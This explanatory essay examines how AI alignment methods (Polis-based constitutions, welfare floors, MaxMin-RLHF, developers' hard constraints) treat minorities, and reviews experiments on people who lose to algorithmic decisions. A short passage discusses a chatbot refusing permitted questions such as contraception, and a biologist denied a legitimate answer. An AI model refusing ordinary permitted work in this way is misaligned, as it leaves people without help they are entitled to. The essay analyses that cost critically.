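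When a note fails, the post stays uncorrected. This default favours the author of a misleading post over the people it misleads, just as a supermajority rule in a legislature favours those who like the existing law.

### Polis and a constitution drafted by the public

Polis is an online tool that lets people write statements about a subject and vote on each other's. It sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they voted, and ranks statements by "group-aware consensus". For each group, Polis estimates the share of voters who agree, then it multiplies the shares together:

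$$\prod_{g} \frac{A_g + 1}{N_g + 2}$$

$N_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who voted on the statement, and $A_g$ is the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 keep a few early votes from producing an extreme score. Suppose one group has 800 voters and another has 200. A statement with 98% support in the first and 40% in the second has 86% support overall but scores only 0.39. A statement with 80% and 70% support has only 78% overall but scores 0.56, so it ranks higher. Because the score multiplies the groups' shares, strong opposition in any one group lowers it, however small the group is. Chooi and colleagues point out that this protects only the groups that the software identifies, whereas the proportional veto covers every possible group.

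In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements on how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers kept statements with high group-aware consensus, merged similar ones and reworded them as principles. They then used these principles to train a small model by Anthropic's constitutional method. About half of the ideas matched those in the constitution Anthropic had written itself.

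The researchers compared this model with one trained on Anthropic's constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. The experiment does not show that the cross-group rule reduced the bias, because the researchers did not train a third model on the statements that a simple majority preferred. They also did not test whether participants who had wanted other principles accepted the result.

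One statement that failed for lack of agreement between the groups would have told the AI to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. The rule intended to stop one side from dominating therefore also blocked a principle meant to protect minorities. The two groups Polis found were broad camps of opinion, and a marginalised community may be too small or too scattered to form a group of its own.

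Some of these principles might win agreement if they were better worded. *Beyond Majority*, a thesis from the MIT Media Lab, used a language model to rewrite policy proposals so that groups would agree on them more, while keeping the proposals' intent. Agreement rose among simulated respondents, but the simulation matched real opinion poorly at the start, so the thesis treats the results as useful only for screening ideas. A rewritten principle may also win agreement by becoming vague, and then the dispute returns when a model has to apply it.

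### The default when a model has to answer

A rule that requires broad agreement before training can change a chatbot's behaviour needs a default for every question on which people disagree. Without agreement, Community Notes can leave a post without a note and a legislature can keep the existing law, but a chatbot still has to give some response, even if the raters never agreed on what it should be.

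The default could be the starting model. Standard RLHF already leans this way because it penalizes drifting from that model. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90% of the time, 60% of raters prefer B, and the developer requires a two-thirds majority for any change. The model keeps giving A, so the 40% who prefer A get their way only because A was more common in the text the model learned from. Chooi and colleagues cite evidence that such models are more politically moderate before later training than after it, which makes them more plausible as a neutral default. But they also reproduce prejudices that were common in their data, and the people targeted would need a supermajority to remove those prejudices.

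Alternatively, the developer could decide whenever the groups disagree. The stricter the rule, the more often the developer would decide, so a measure meant to restrain the majority would give power to the company. McGann sees the same effect in the European Union, where the Commission gains influence because member states need a large majority or unanimity to act and so find it hard to overrule the Commission.

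Refusing to answer also has winners and losers, even though it looks more neutral. Suppose a chatbot may discuss contraception only if three quarters of raters approve, and 30% object. It then refuses everyone, including the 70% who wanted an answer. Those who suffer most may be teenagers with nobody else to ask, who are themselves a vulnerable minority. On a question such as how best to reduce inequality, the model could instead describe each group's view. A system that allocates kidneys does not have that option, because a kidney is wasted if the system refuses to decide.

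Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that people should first decide together whether to develop and use an AI system for a given purpose at all. This decision has a clearer default than later ones. If a housing office needed agreement across groups to introduce such a system and could not get it, staff would keep allocating flats as before. Everyone would at least know what they were keeping, but applicants whom the staff already treat unfairly would have the most to lose from the delay.

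## Limits that no majority can override

Under a supermajority rule, a large enough majority can still do whatever it likes to the people it outvotes. A fixed limit rules out some outcomes no matter how many people want them. Constitutions do this by listing rights, and AI developers do it by writing rules that a model must follow whatever its users or raters prefer. Such limits could protect a minority that is too small to block anything by voting, but somebody has to decide what the limits are.

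### Side constraints and trumps

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick sets out the idea of a side constraint, a limit on what may be done that holds however many people would gain from crossing it. He contrasts it with the goal of minimising rights violations. Suppose a mob enraged by a crime will burn down part of a town unless the authorities punish somebody, and the only person they can punish is innocent. If they aim to minimise violations, they should punish that person, because the mob would otherwise violate many more people's rights. A side constraint forbids it. Nozick's reason is that people lead separate lives, so a gain to others does not make up for what one person loses. He leaves open whether a constraint still holds when keeping it would lead to a catastrophe.

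The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, meaning that a right defeats the ordinary argument that a policy would make the community better off overall. His version is less strict than Nozick's. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he allows a government to override a right to prevent a catastrophe, to protect someone else's rights, or even to obtain a clear and major public benefit, but not merely because the community would be somewhat better off overall.

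Dworkin also argues that totals can mislead because people have "external" preferences about what others should get, as well as preferences about their own lives. If many citizens want a despised group to have less, counting every preference makes their contempt a reason to give the group less. Raters can also express external preferences, as when someone marks down a chatbot's answer because it speaks respectfully of another religion. That rating reflects a view about how the model should treat other people. The developer cannot pick out and remove such preferences afterwards. By Dworkin's reasoning, this is a case for limits that the ratings cannot change.

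### Disagreement about rights

Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, objects that citizens who all take rights seriously still disagree about them, on issues such as abortion and hate speech. He makes this argument in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) and a 2006 article on judicial review. When a constitution puts rights beyond the legislature's reach, judges settle these disputes instead, and they also disagree and decide by majority vote. In 2015 the US Supreme Court recognised a right of same-sex couples to marry by five votes to four. In 1857 it held by seven votes to two that Black Americans could not be citizens. Waldron concludes that judicial review replaces a majority of voters or their representatives with a majority of judges, and denies citizens an equal say on the questions that matter most to them.

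The best objection to letting majorities decide rights concerns persistent minorities. An equal say is worth little to people who always lose, and a majority that decides those people's rights is judging its own case. Waldron responds by distinguishing the people who win a vote from the people who benefit from the decision. Women and men vote on both sides of the abortion question, so a defeat on it does not by itself show that one group is oppressing another. The danger of oppression is greatest when the same people win the vote and gain from it, as in Ingham and Kolodny's example of repeated votes on white supremacy.

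Waldron limits his argument against judicial review to societies with working democratic institutions where most people care about minority rights. He accepts that the case for judicial review may be stronger where prejudice shuts a minority out of ordinary politics, which may be the situation of a persistent minority. Even there, fixed limits help only if their interpreters are less prejudiced than the voters, and the judges who decided Dred Scott in 1857 were not.

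### A welfare floor in numbers

A welfare floor is the minimum welfare that the chosen policy must guarantee every person or group. Suppose an AI system chooses between two policies for a majority of three people and a minority of one. A welfare score of zero means a person is as well off as they would be with neither policy.

| Policy | Each majority member | Minority member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
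| A | +1 | −2 | 1 |
| C | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.7 |

A system that maximises total welfare always chooses A. Now require that nobody's average welfare falls below zero. If the system uses A a share $q$ of the time and C otherwise, the minority member gets

$$-2q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 - 2.1q$$

This is at least zero if $q$ is at most 1/21, about 4.8%. The total is $0.7 + 0.3q$, so the system should use A as often as the floor allows, for a total of about 0.71.

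A planner could get close to this result by counting the minority member's welfare more heavily. With an extra weight of 1/7, or about 0.14, on that member, A and C come out exactly equal. Below that weight the planner always chooses A, and above it the planner always chooses C. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in general, the best policy under a floor also maximises a weighted total, with extra weight only on people whose welfare is exactly at the floor. The extra weight also measures how much the total falls as the floor rises. Raising the minority member's floor from 0 to 0.1 would lower the total by 0.1 × 0.14, or about 0.014.

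A floor still differs from a heavy penalty, because the weight needed to match it depends on how many people want A. In this table the majority grows while the minority still has one member:

| Majority members | Total under A | Total under C | Most the floor allows A | Extra weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 4.8% | 0.14 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.9 | 4.8% | 0.52 |
| 30 | 28 | 6.1 | 4.8% | 10.4 |
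| 300 | 298 | 60.1 | 4.8% | 113 |

If the designer had fixed the extra weight at 10, it would protect the minority member against 20 people but not against 30. The floor gives the same protection against any number of people.

However, this floor holds only on average. Over 21 decisions, the minority member gains 0.1 twenty times and loses 2 once. That may be acceptable if the loss is a tedious answer from a chatbot, but not if it is an eviction. If A violates the minority member's rights, a side constraint forbids it every time and leaves only C. In this example, the group's total would then be 0.7, only 0.014 less than under the floor.

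Developers can rarely build a strict constraint by training alone. Under the standard objective, subtracting 5 points from an output's score at an optimisation strength of 1 makes the output about 148 times less likely relative to the others, but still possible. If raters like the output enough to add 5 points to its score, they cancel the penalty. A rule that a model learns through rewards is therefore closer to a heavy penalty than to a strict constraint, however absolute its wording. To block an output completely, a developer needs some other means, such as a separate filter, and filters also make mistakes.

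### Harm-bounded alignment

Wojtowicz and colleagues call training with welfare floors harm-bounded alignment. They first estimate what each person wants from that person's own choices, instead of pooling everyone's ratings. They then measure how well a model serves person $n$ as

$$U_n = \mathbb{E}\left[d_n\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

Here $d_n$ is how much more the person values the first of two outputs than the second, and $p$ is the chance that the model picks the first. The formula averages over all the questions the model will be asked. If someone values the first output 2 units more, a model that picks it 80% of the time is worth 0.6 to them on that question, and one that picks it 10% of the time is worth −0.8. A model that picks at random is worth zero to everyone. The method finds the model that gives the highest total welfare while keeping each person at or above their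 floor.

A floor of zero therefore guarantees only that the model serves each person at least as well as random choice would. This protection is modest, but it is always possible because random choice itself meets the floor. Designers can instead limit each person's loss to a fixed fraction of their best possible outcome, or require that everyone do at least as well as they would if the model followed the preferences of a randomly drawn person.

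Among the 2,387 chatbot raters, RLHF, the model with the highest total welfare, and following a random person all left some people worse off than random choice. These people mostly wanted the opposite of what the model tended to do. Floors removed the harm below the chosen level, but average welfare fell as the floors rose.

A small number of raters caused most of that loss. If one rater among thousands had preferences exactly opposite to the average on every question, whatever raised the total would harm that rater, so a floor of zero for them would hold the total down to zero, no better than random choice. Nobody in the data had to be this extreme for the effect to appear. When Wojtowicz and colleagues removed a rater whose floor was affecting the model, everyone else gained because the model could move back towards the unrestricted best. The pattern was much the same when each rater could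 lose up to 5% of their own best possible outcome. Giving every individual a floor thus resembles giving each of them a veto, and the size of the loss depends on the least compatible people.

The others gained by overriding these raters, which doesn't show that the raters were asking for too much. The calculation may also have picked out the wrong people. The researchers had an average of 57 comparisons per rater, and the preferences they estimated predicted about 75% of the choices they had held back for testing. When they split each person's data in half and used each half to estimate how much that rater's presence affected the others, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. Some raters who seemed to make others worse off may have been careless or unlucky. The researchers also described the responses using 15 features, and a floor cannot protect a concern that those features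 leave out.

People also have a reason to exaggerate when floors depend on what they report. In the four-person example, suppose the minority member claims that A would lower their welfare by 5 units instead of 2. The system would then use A only 2% of the time, and the member's true average welfare would rise from zero to about 0.06. Inferring preferences from people's choices makes such lies harder to tell but does not remove the incentive.

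Wojtowicz and colleagues describe two other limits that show the trade-offs a designer faces. Under a "public spirit" rule, people accept some personal loss if the group gains enough. If the minority member gives the group's average welfare half the weight when judging a policy, the rule allows A 13.6% of the time instead of 4.8%. Many losers may feel this way about a reasonable sacrifice, but the protection weakens as the majority's gains grow. The other limit caps how much everyone else can lose to accommodate one person. It would limit the losses caused by accommodating the most demanding raters, but would protect those raters less.

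### Training for the group that is worst off

Setting one common floor as high as it can go leads to the max-min rule, which makes the worst-off person or group as well off as possible. In the four-person example, this means always choosing C. If a third policy gave all four people 0.11 each, the rule would select it over C because the minority member would rise from 0.1 to 0.11, even though each majority member would fall from 0.2 to 0.11. A majority of 300 people would lose 27 units in total so that one person could gain 0.01.

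Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied this rule to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They prove that a single reward model must serve some groups badly, and that the guaranteed shortfall grows as a group becomes smaller and its preferences more distinctive. To sort raters into groups, their method fits a separate reward model to each group, moves each rater to the group whose model best predicts their choices, and repeats until the groups settle. It then trains the language model in steps, each time improving its score for whichever group is currently doing worst.

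In a small test, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write about films. Simulated raters in the majority (80%) wanted positive text, and those in the minority (20%) wanted short text. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long-winded text, while max-min training produced text that was both positive and short. Larger tests used a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 playing the raters and also judging the results on 50 questions. These are the percentages of comparisons in which the trained model beat the original one:

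| Simulated group | RLHF, groups split 10 to 1 | RLHF, groups split evenly | Max-min training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, majority | 55.1 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| First test, minority | 45.1 | 52.0 | 60.0 |
| Second test, majority | 54.0 | 53.7 | 54.5 |
| Second test, minority | 46.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| Third test, majority | 56.0 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Third test, minority | 45.0 | 52.6 | 55.6 |

When majority raters outnumbered minority raters 10 to 1, ordinary training made the model worse for the minority than doing nothing would have. This happened because the reward model became less accurate about the minority's choices. In the first test, it predicted them correctly 70% of the time when the groups were equal, but only 42% of the time at 10 to 1, which is worse than guessing.

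Max-min training does not seem to have harmed the majority, but the tests made this easy to achieve. In the film test, the majority did not care about length and the minority did not care about tone, so one text could satisfy both. In all three larger tests, the trained model beat the original for both groups, so their preferences were at least partly compatible. When two patients need the same kidney, no decision can give both what they need. Chakraborty and colleagues also appear to have learned the groups' preferences from equal numbers of raters, so the even split is the fairer comparison. Max-min training has a smaller advantage there, and with 50 questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

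Finding the worst-off group is harder than the method makes it seem. Predictions depend only on differences between scores, so a developer could add 10 points to every score for one group without changing any prediction. That group would then look better off and might lose its priority. The developer therefore has to set a zero point for each group, for which Wojtowicz and colleagues use random choice, and also has to choose the number of groups. With only two, a small religious minority may end up inside a larger group that outvotes it, and max-min training would protect only the larger group's average.

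### The fixed rules of Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have adopted limits that look more like side constraints than welfare floors. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude that includes "hard constraints". Claude must never give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack, according to Fortune (2026), and must not "kill or disempower" humanity, according to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026). The constraints also forbid producing child sexual abuse material and helping a group seize illegitimate, sweeping control over society. Anthropic says these rules restrict Claude's own actions and do not set goals for it to promote, which is the same distinction Nozick drew between constraints and goals. Claude must never help make a bioweapon, for example, but it is not required to do whatever would prevent others from making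 one.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules, the *Model Spec* (2025), begins with "red-line principles" and describes human safety and human rights as paramount to the company's mission. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which the company reorganised the document in October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimisation includes respecting firm safety boundaries, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

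These rules mainly protect the public from catastrophe and misuse. A ban on helping with bioweapons protects everyone, whichever side they take in a disagreement about the model's behaviour. Some rules come closer to minority rights. OpenAI's 2025 red lines rule out using its models for persecution, and Anthropic tells Claude not to help a business discriminate illegally against its users. But a model can treat a minority badly without coming close to breaking any of these rules, such as by answering questions about its faith evasively or misunderstanding its dialect. In such cases the developers rely mostly on the model's judgment. Anthropic's constitution lists fairness and the safety of vulnerable groups among many considerations for Claude to weigh, so others can outweigh them.

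Developers draw the line here for a practical reason. People largely agree that a model should not help with a bioweapons attack, and it is fairly easy to tell when it has. They disagree about what fair treatment of a religious minority requires, which is Waldron's point, and a rigid rule on a disputed question could do unforeseen harm. Even widely supported limits have losers, such as a biologist whose legitimate question the model refuses to answer.

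### Who sets the limits

AI companies set these limits. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI writes the Spec, fixes the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, while other businesses and users give instructions within those boundaries. OpenAI is wary of training models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because it says that would mean judging morality at a very broad level. But the company also makes a moral judgment when it sets a red line or decides whose instructions come first.

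In an article featured in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany welcomes the openness of Anthropic's constitution, which even discloses that the company's interests generally take precedence over users'. Mowshowitz notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document does not settle who controls changes to it. He thinks it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, since it is at best a second draft on very difficult questions.

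That flexibility makes the limits less secure than constitutional rights. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would weaken its guarantee of human dignity. A company can loosen a limit by publishing a new version of its rules. Waldron's objection to judges therefore applies more strongly to developers. Judges hear both sides and give reasons, and in many countries elected politicians help to appoint them. A company's staff don't have to hear from the people their rules affect or give them reasons, and those people's elected politicians have no role in appointing the staff.

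Developers would still have this power if they left out explicit limits. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that welfare floors concentrate power in whoever sets them, but argue that ordinary RLHF already distributes harm through the choice of raters, and that their method makes the consequences visible enough to dispute. They leave others to decide who should set the floors.

A published floor would give losers something specific to complain about. A group could ask an outside body to measure its members' preferences and check whether the model leaves them below the floor, much as a tenant can ask an inspector whether a flat meets the legal standard. The group couldn't check compliance with an instruction like "Be fair to vulnerable groups" in this way. The complaint would achieve little unless the outside body could order the developer to change the model. The group would also need protection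 against the developer lowering the floor. The developer could agree to give the group, or whoever speaks for it, a veto over that change.

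## Experiments on people who lose to an algorithm

Some people will get decisions they did not want from an AI system, however carefully its developer limits what it may do. Esaiasson and colleagues' experiments suggest that those people will care more about the result than about the procedure. If so, handing a decision from a person to an algorithm should matter little to them, because it is a change of procedure. But losers might resent an algorithm more than a person because they think it cannot understand their case, or less because it has no friends to favour.

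Researchers have run many experiments on how people react to decisions by algorithms, and some compare these reactions with reactions to human decisions. Few measure losers' consent, because most report only the average reaction.

### What an average can hide

Suppose that half of the people affected by a decision win and half lose, and that they rate how acceptable it is from 0 to 1. These invented ratings show two ways in which people could dislike an algorithm:

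| | Human decides | Algorithm decides, and everyone minds | Algorithm decides, and only losers mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Losers | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If everyone minds the algorithm, losing lowers acceptance by the same 0.4 as with a human decider. If only losers mind it, losing lowers acceptance by 0.6, so the algorithm has made defeat harder to accept. The algorithm's average is 0.1 lower than the human's in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to check whether the gap between winners and losers changes with the decider. Statisticians call such a change an interaction.

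People's general preferences are even weaker evidence of how they take a loss. According to *Worse Than Human?* (2022), consumers would rather have an algorithm than a person decide about them in a range of situations, mainly because of cost, speed and accuracy. AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) describes research by Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen in which benefits and control, not the type of decider, determined whether people accepted automated decisions. But someone who chooses the faster decider before knowing the result may regret it after a rejection.

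### Failing an algorithm's test

*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) reports an experiment on 579 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers read about an algorithm that would decide who received a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. They entered their worker ID, believing that the algorithm would check their record, and then learned whether they had passed. The researchers had assigned the results at random and told the workers so at the end.

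The researchers also varied how the algorithm treated different groups. Some workers read that its error rates were nearly the same for everyone. Others read that it was wrong about 2.6% of men and 10.7% of women, and that its error rates also differed widely by age and race.

Failing lowered workers' fairness ratings by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, while reading about the biased error rates lowered them by 0.40. On these estimates, workers who passed under the biased algorithm would rate it about 0.6 points fairer than workers who failed under the unbiased algorithm would rate that one. Failing also lowered ratings among workers who had expected to fail, so surprise does not fully explain the reaction.

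Wang and colleagues warn that anyone who uses user feedback to judge whether an algorithm is fair must allow for this effect. The warning is also relevant to training for majority approval, because most raters may approve of a model that gives them what they want even when they know it makes more mistakes about a minority.

The researchers found that the effect of failing was stronger for women and weaker for people with postgraduate degrees. But no group received its result from a human alone, so they could not test whether workers would have taken failure better from a person. They measured perceived fairness rather than acceptance.

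### A topic from a lecturer or an AI

In *AI-Based Decision Making* (2026), Esch, Fares and colleagues compared human and AI deciders and recorded how favourable people found the result. Their 329 participants were students in 39 courses at a German university who needed topics for presentations or projects. The students ranked the topics online. In some courses the lecturer said an AI would allocate the topics, and in others the lecturer claimed to be doing it personally. The same matching program allocated the topics in every course. Lecturers who claimed to be deciding paused for two or three minutes to make this believable.

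Afterwards, students rated the allocation for fairness, trust, satisfaction and outrage on five-point scales, and said how favourable it was for them. Average fairness ratings stayed between 3.66 and 3.79 regardless of who had supposedly decided. Students' opinions of their own topics mattered much more. Those who liked their topic thought the process fairer, trusted the decider more and felt less outrage. Telling students that the process was fair made no difference.

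The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, to weigh the evidence that there were no effects. The fairness ratings were about five times as likely if the decider made no difference as if it did. They were about eleven times as likely if the outcome had the same effect for both deciders as if its effect differed. This is fairly direct evidence that, in this setting, losing to an AI feels no worse than losing to a person.

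The setting was mild, though, because a disappointing presentation topic does little harm, and matching topics to students' rankings is a mechanical task that needs no judgment of anyone's worth. The researchers also did not assign good and bad topics at random. Students who distrusted the process may have liked their topics less for that reason, which would exaggerate the effect of the outcome. Esch and colleagues suggest testing very unfavourable results, and cite research by Yalcin and others (2022) that did find an interaction between the decision-maker and the outcome. People were less pleased when an algorithm accepted them than when a person did, but the difference was smaller for rejections. This pattern does not suggest that losers have a special grievance against algorithms.

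### Appeals and human review

An appeal lets losers challenge an algorithm's decision. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, tested the effect of appeals as part of nine surveys, each with between 384 and 538 respondents in the United States. Respondents read 20 to 30 short descriptions of decisions by companies, such as whether to hire an applicant, pay an insurance claim or take down a video. They used a slider to show how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate. The slider ran from −100 to 100, but respondents did not see the numbers.

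These were the average ratings for algorithms' decisions, with and without a right to appeal to a review board:

| Decision | No appeal mentioned | Appeal available |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 33 | 36 |
| Bad outcome | −4 | 18 |
| Good outcome, partly based on race | −34 | −25 |
| Bad outcome, partly based on race | −44 | −33 |

The appeal raised the rating of a bad outcome by 22 points and halved the gap between the ratings of good and bad outcomes. When the algorithm had used a person's race, the appeal helped less, and respondents rated even a good outcome with an appeal well below a bad outcome where there was no appeal and race was not used. Respondents also objected to decisions based partly on the day of the week, which is arbitrary but not discriminatory, and an appeal reduced that objection only slightly.

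The 22-point figure probably overstates the benefit, because it appears to come from comparing respondents in different surveys. In the survey that combined good and bad outcomes with different safeguards, an appeal raised ratings by 8 points on average, compared with telling people only that a computer had decided. A bad outcome lowered ratings by 27 points. An independent audit added 3 points, and a professional hired to oversee the system made no clear difference. An assessment of the system's impact lowered ratings by about 5 points, perhaps because people see it as paperwork that doesn't help the person affected.

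Wang and colleagues also found little benefit from human involvement. Telling some workers that staff would consider each of the algorithm's decisions case by case did not significantly change fairness ratings. Workers who failed gave slightly lower ratings with human review than without it, although chance could explain the difference. Publishing details of how the algorithm worked did not significantly raise ratings either, and it made workers react more strongly to biased error rates.

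Staff review and an appeal both bring in a human, but only an appeal gives the loser another chance to win. A worker who fails after staff have reviewed the case has lost to both the algorithm and the staff. Martin and Waldman's respondents read only that an appeal was possible, so their ratings do not show how people react when an appeal fails.

Martin and Waldman's respondents were also judging what happened to somebody else, which may explain why the two experiments seem to disagree about discrimination. Wang and colleagues' workers gave more weight to a personal failure than to bias against groups, whereas Martin and Waldman's respondents objected more to the use of race than to a bad outcome. People may judge a system by their own result if they have one, and otherwise by its principles. The experiments also described the algorithms differently, and one that uses race openly is more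 offensive than one with uneven error rates. If bystanders do care more about discrimination, a minority that loses to a biased algorithm may find more support among people with nothing at stake than among those the algorithm has favoured.

### Losing to a person or to an algorithm

Martin and Waldman ran one survey in which humans made all the decisions. The most similar of the surveys on algorithms also varied the outcome and the reasons for the decision. A bad outcome lowered ratings by 13 points when a human had decided and by 15 when an algorithm had. The average rating was −17 for humans and −21 for algorithms. Different people answered the two surveys, so these small differences may not be due to whether a human or an algorithm decided.

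The effect of the outcome on perceived fairness is also similar to what researchers have found for human decisions. The table converts the results to scales from 0 to 1:

| Decider and experiment | What people rated | Effect of a favourable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, Esaiasson and colleagues' experiment on religious symbols | Fairness | 0.20 |
| Algorithm, Wang and colleagues | Fairness | 0.17 |
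| Humans, Martin and Waldman | Legitimacy | 0.06 |
| Algorithm, Martin and Waldman | Legitimacy | 0.08 |

The effects on legitimacy are small partly because many of the decisions in those surveys relied on race or the day of the week, which respondents disliked regardless of the outcome. In a survey that left out such reasons, the outcome of an algorithm's decision changed ratings by 0.22.

The table has no figure for how far people accept an algorithm's decision that affects them. When humans decided, the outcome had its largest effect on acceptance, with a median effect of 0.34 in the Swedish experiments. Losers may care as much about the outcome when an algorithm decides, but ratings of fairness and legitimacy cannot establish this.

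The kind of loss people suffer may also matter. Martin and Waldman expected people to be stricter about important decisions, and respondents did give algorithms lower ratings for hiring and insurance than for music and advertisements. But the gap in ratings between good and bad outcomes was about 60 points for the unimportant decisions and 27 for the important ones. This may be because the bad outcomes were of different kinds. A music service that plays songs a listener dislikes has made a mistake, while a shop that turns down an applicant may have had good reasons. Someone who loses a fair contest has less to complain about than someone the algorithm has misjudged.

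### An AI that divides a budget or places wind turbines

When an authority decides for a whole population, the losers' complaint may be that nobody consulted them. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, examined such a decision by building on an experiment that Starke and Lünich had published in 2020. In the earlier experiment, 572 people, recruited through a German survey panel, read about the European Union's annual budget. They all saw the same division of the money. Some read that politicians decided on it, some that an AI system did, and some that an AI system proposed it and politicians passed it. These are the differences from a decision by politicians alone, on five-point scales:

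| What people rated | AI proposes, politicians decide | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Fairness and suitability of the process | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Progress towards the budget's goals | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Acceptance of the decision | +0.03 | −0.35 |

Every rating was clearly lower when the AI decided alone. When politicians kept the final say, the only rating that clearly differed was citizens' chance to take part. On a scale from 0 to 1, leaving the decision to AI lowered acceptance by about 0.09. That is similar to the difference between a referendum and a decision by experts in the Swedish experiment on religious symbols, and much smaller than the usual effect of getting one's way.

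Starke and Lünich did not analyse losers, and it would have been hard to do so because they had not asked people how they wanted to spend the money. Their measure of acceptance also included agreement and satisfaction with the decision, so someone who consented to the budget despite disliking it would have received only a middling score.

In the 2026 experiment, 1,205 Germans evaluated a process for choosing wind turbine sites. In one version, a council of citizens selected possible areas, and in the other, an AI system proposed sites using data that included local opinion. A regional authority made the final decision in both. Respondents rated the influence of people like them 0.23 points higher on a five-point scale when there was a citizens' council. They did not rate the fairness of the process, its likely success or the acceptability of the decision any differently. Some respondents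 also read a government minister's warning that energy had become a weapon, which made no difference either.

One version gave citizens a visible role and the other drew on data about them, so the comparison is not purely between humans and AI. Lünich and colleagues point out that ordinary planning procedures rarely include a citizens' council, so the gap might have been smaller if they had compared AI with normal practice.

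Opponents of wind power are the closest group to losers in this experiment. Respondents who were one point more favourable towards wind power rated the decision 0.88 points higher, while ratings differed by about 0.06 points between a council and an AI. The 0.88 figure is probably inflated, for the same reason as in the survey on Luxembourg's climate assembly. The researchers did not report whether opponents were more willing to accept turbines from a council than from an AI, but they found that trust in AI mattered more to acceptance when an AI had proposed the sites.

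Nobody in the experiment faced a turbine near their own home. Lünich and colleagues cite a survey in which half of Germans accepted onshore wind farms in general, but only 35% accepted one within 500 metres of their home. The people most likely to lose from a siting decision may therefore react differently from a national sample.

### An algorithm that follows a random person

*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) reports an experiment in which 212 participants, almost all students in Germany, stood to lose money. Most of them earned tokens worth real money in three tasks, one based on luck, one on effort and one on talent. The researchers then put them in pairs, and each player chose whether a human or an algorithm should divide the pair's tokens. If the two disagreed, chance determined whose choice counted.

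The human was another participant who received a flat fee and was told to be fair. The algorithm relied on an earlier survey of 506 people. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, 76% of those surveyed had left the tokens where they were and 22% split them equally, so the algorithm made those choices with 76% and 22% probability. In effect, it followed a randomly drawn survey respondent, much like the rule that gives a minority its proportional share of decisions.

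Players chose the algorithm over a human 64% of the time. They did so equally often when the human knew which of two paintings each player preferred and so might have favoured a player with the same taste. Fear of bias therefore does not seem to explain the preference. Players who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were somewhat more likely to want a human, perhaps because they hoped a person would let them keep their earnings.

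After seeing the results, however, players were slightly more satisfied with human decisions than with the algorithm's, whatever the division was. This is a reason not to treat people's choice of an algorithm as advance consent to its decisions. The main analysis adjusted for whether players had lost tokens, which makes the comparison between human and algorithm fairer but does not show whether losers in particular preferred a human.

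Players' ratings depended mostly on how much they received and on their ideas of fairness. They tolerated divisions that followed a principle they did not share, but reacted badly to divisions that followed none. This put the algorithm at a disadvantage because it drew separately for each kind of token, so it could reward effort according to one person's idea of fairness and talent according to another's. About 13% of its decisions fitted no single principle, compared with 3% of the humans' decisions.

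This is a problem for using a random draw to protect minorities, because a person who sees a few of its decisions may find no reasoning that connects them. An authority could reduce the problem by drawing one person for a whole set of related decisions, which would keep the set consistent. But the people who disagreed with that person would then lose on everything in the set.

### Workers turned down by an algorithm

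King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* summarises an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv offered American workers on Mechanical Turk a choice of two tasks, one paying $3 and the other $1. Three days later, each worker was told that either an algorithm or a member of staff had judged them suitable or unsuitable for the better-paid task. The researchers had chosen both the decider and the result at random, and everyone did the same work. Four to seven days later, 1,502 of the workers answered a survey, apparently from a different employer, about the use of algorithms in public policy.

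Many of the workers the researchers turned down were unhappy about it, and they complained in similar terms whether an algorithm or a person had made the decision. One wrote that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally", and another that a member of staff called Daniel was "clueless about me".

Having an algorithm as a boss did not change workers' views on whether governments should use algorithms to grant parole, allocate food stamps or send out police patrols. The researchers examined losers separately on this question and found that workers whom the algorithm had turned down were no more opposed to such uses than other workers. Reading experts' comments about AI as part of the task did change workers' views. Those who read mostly positive comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building.

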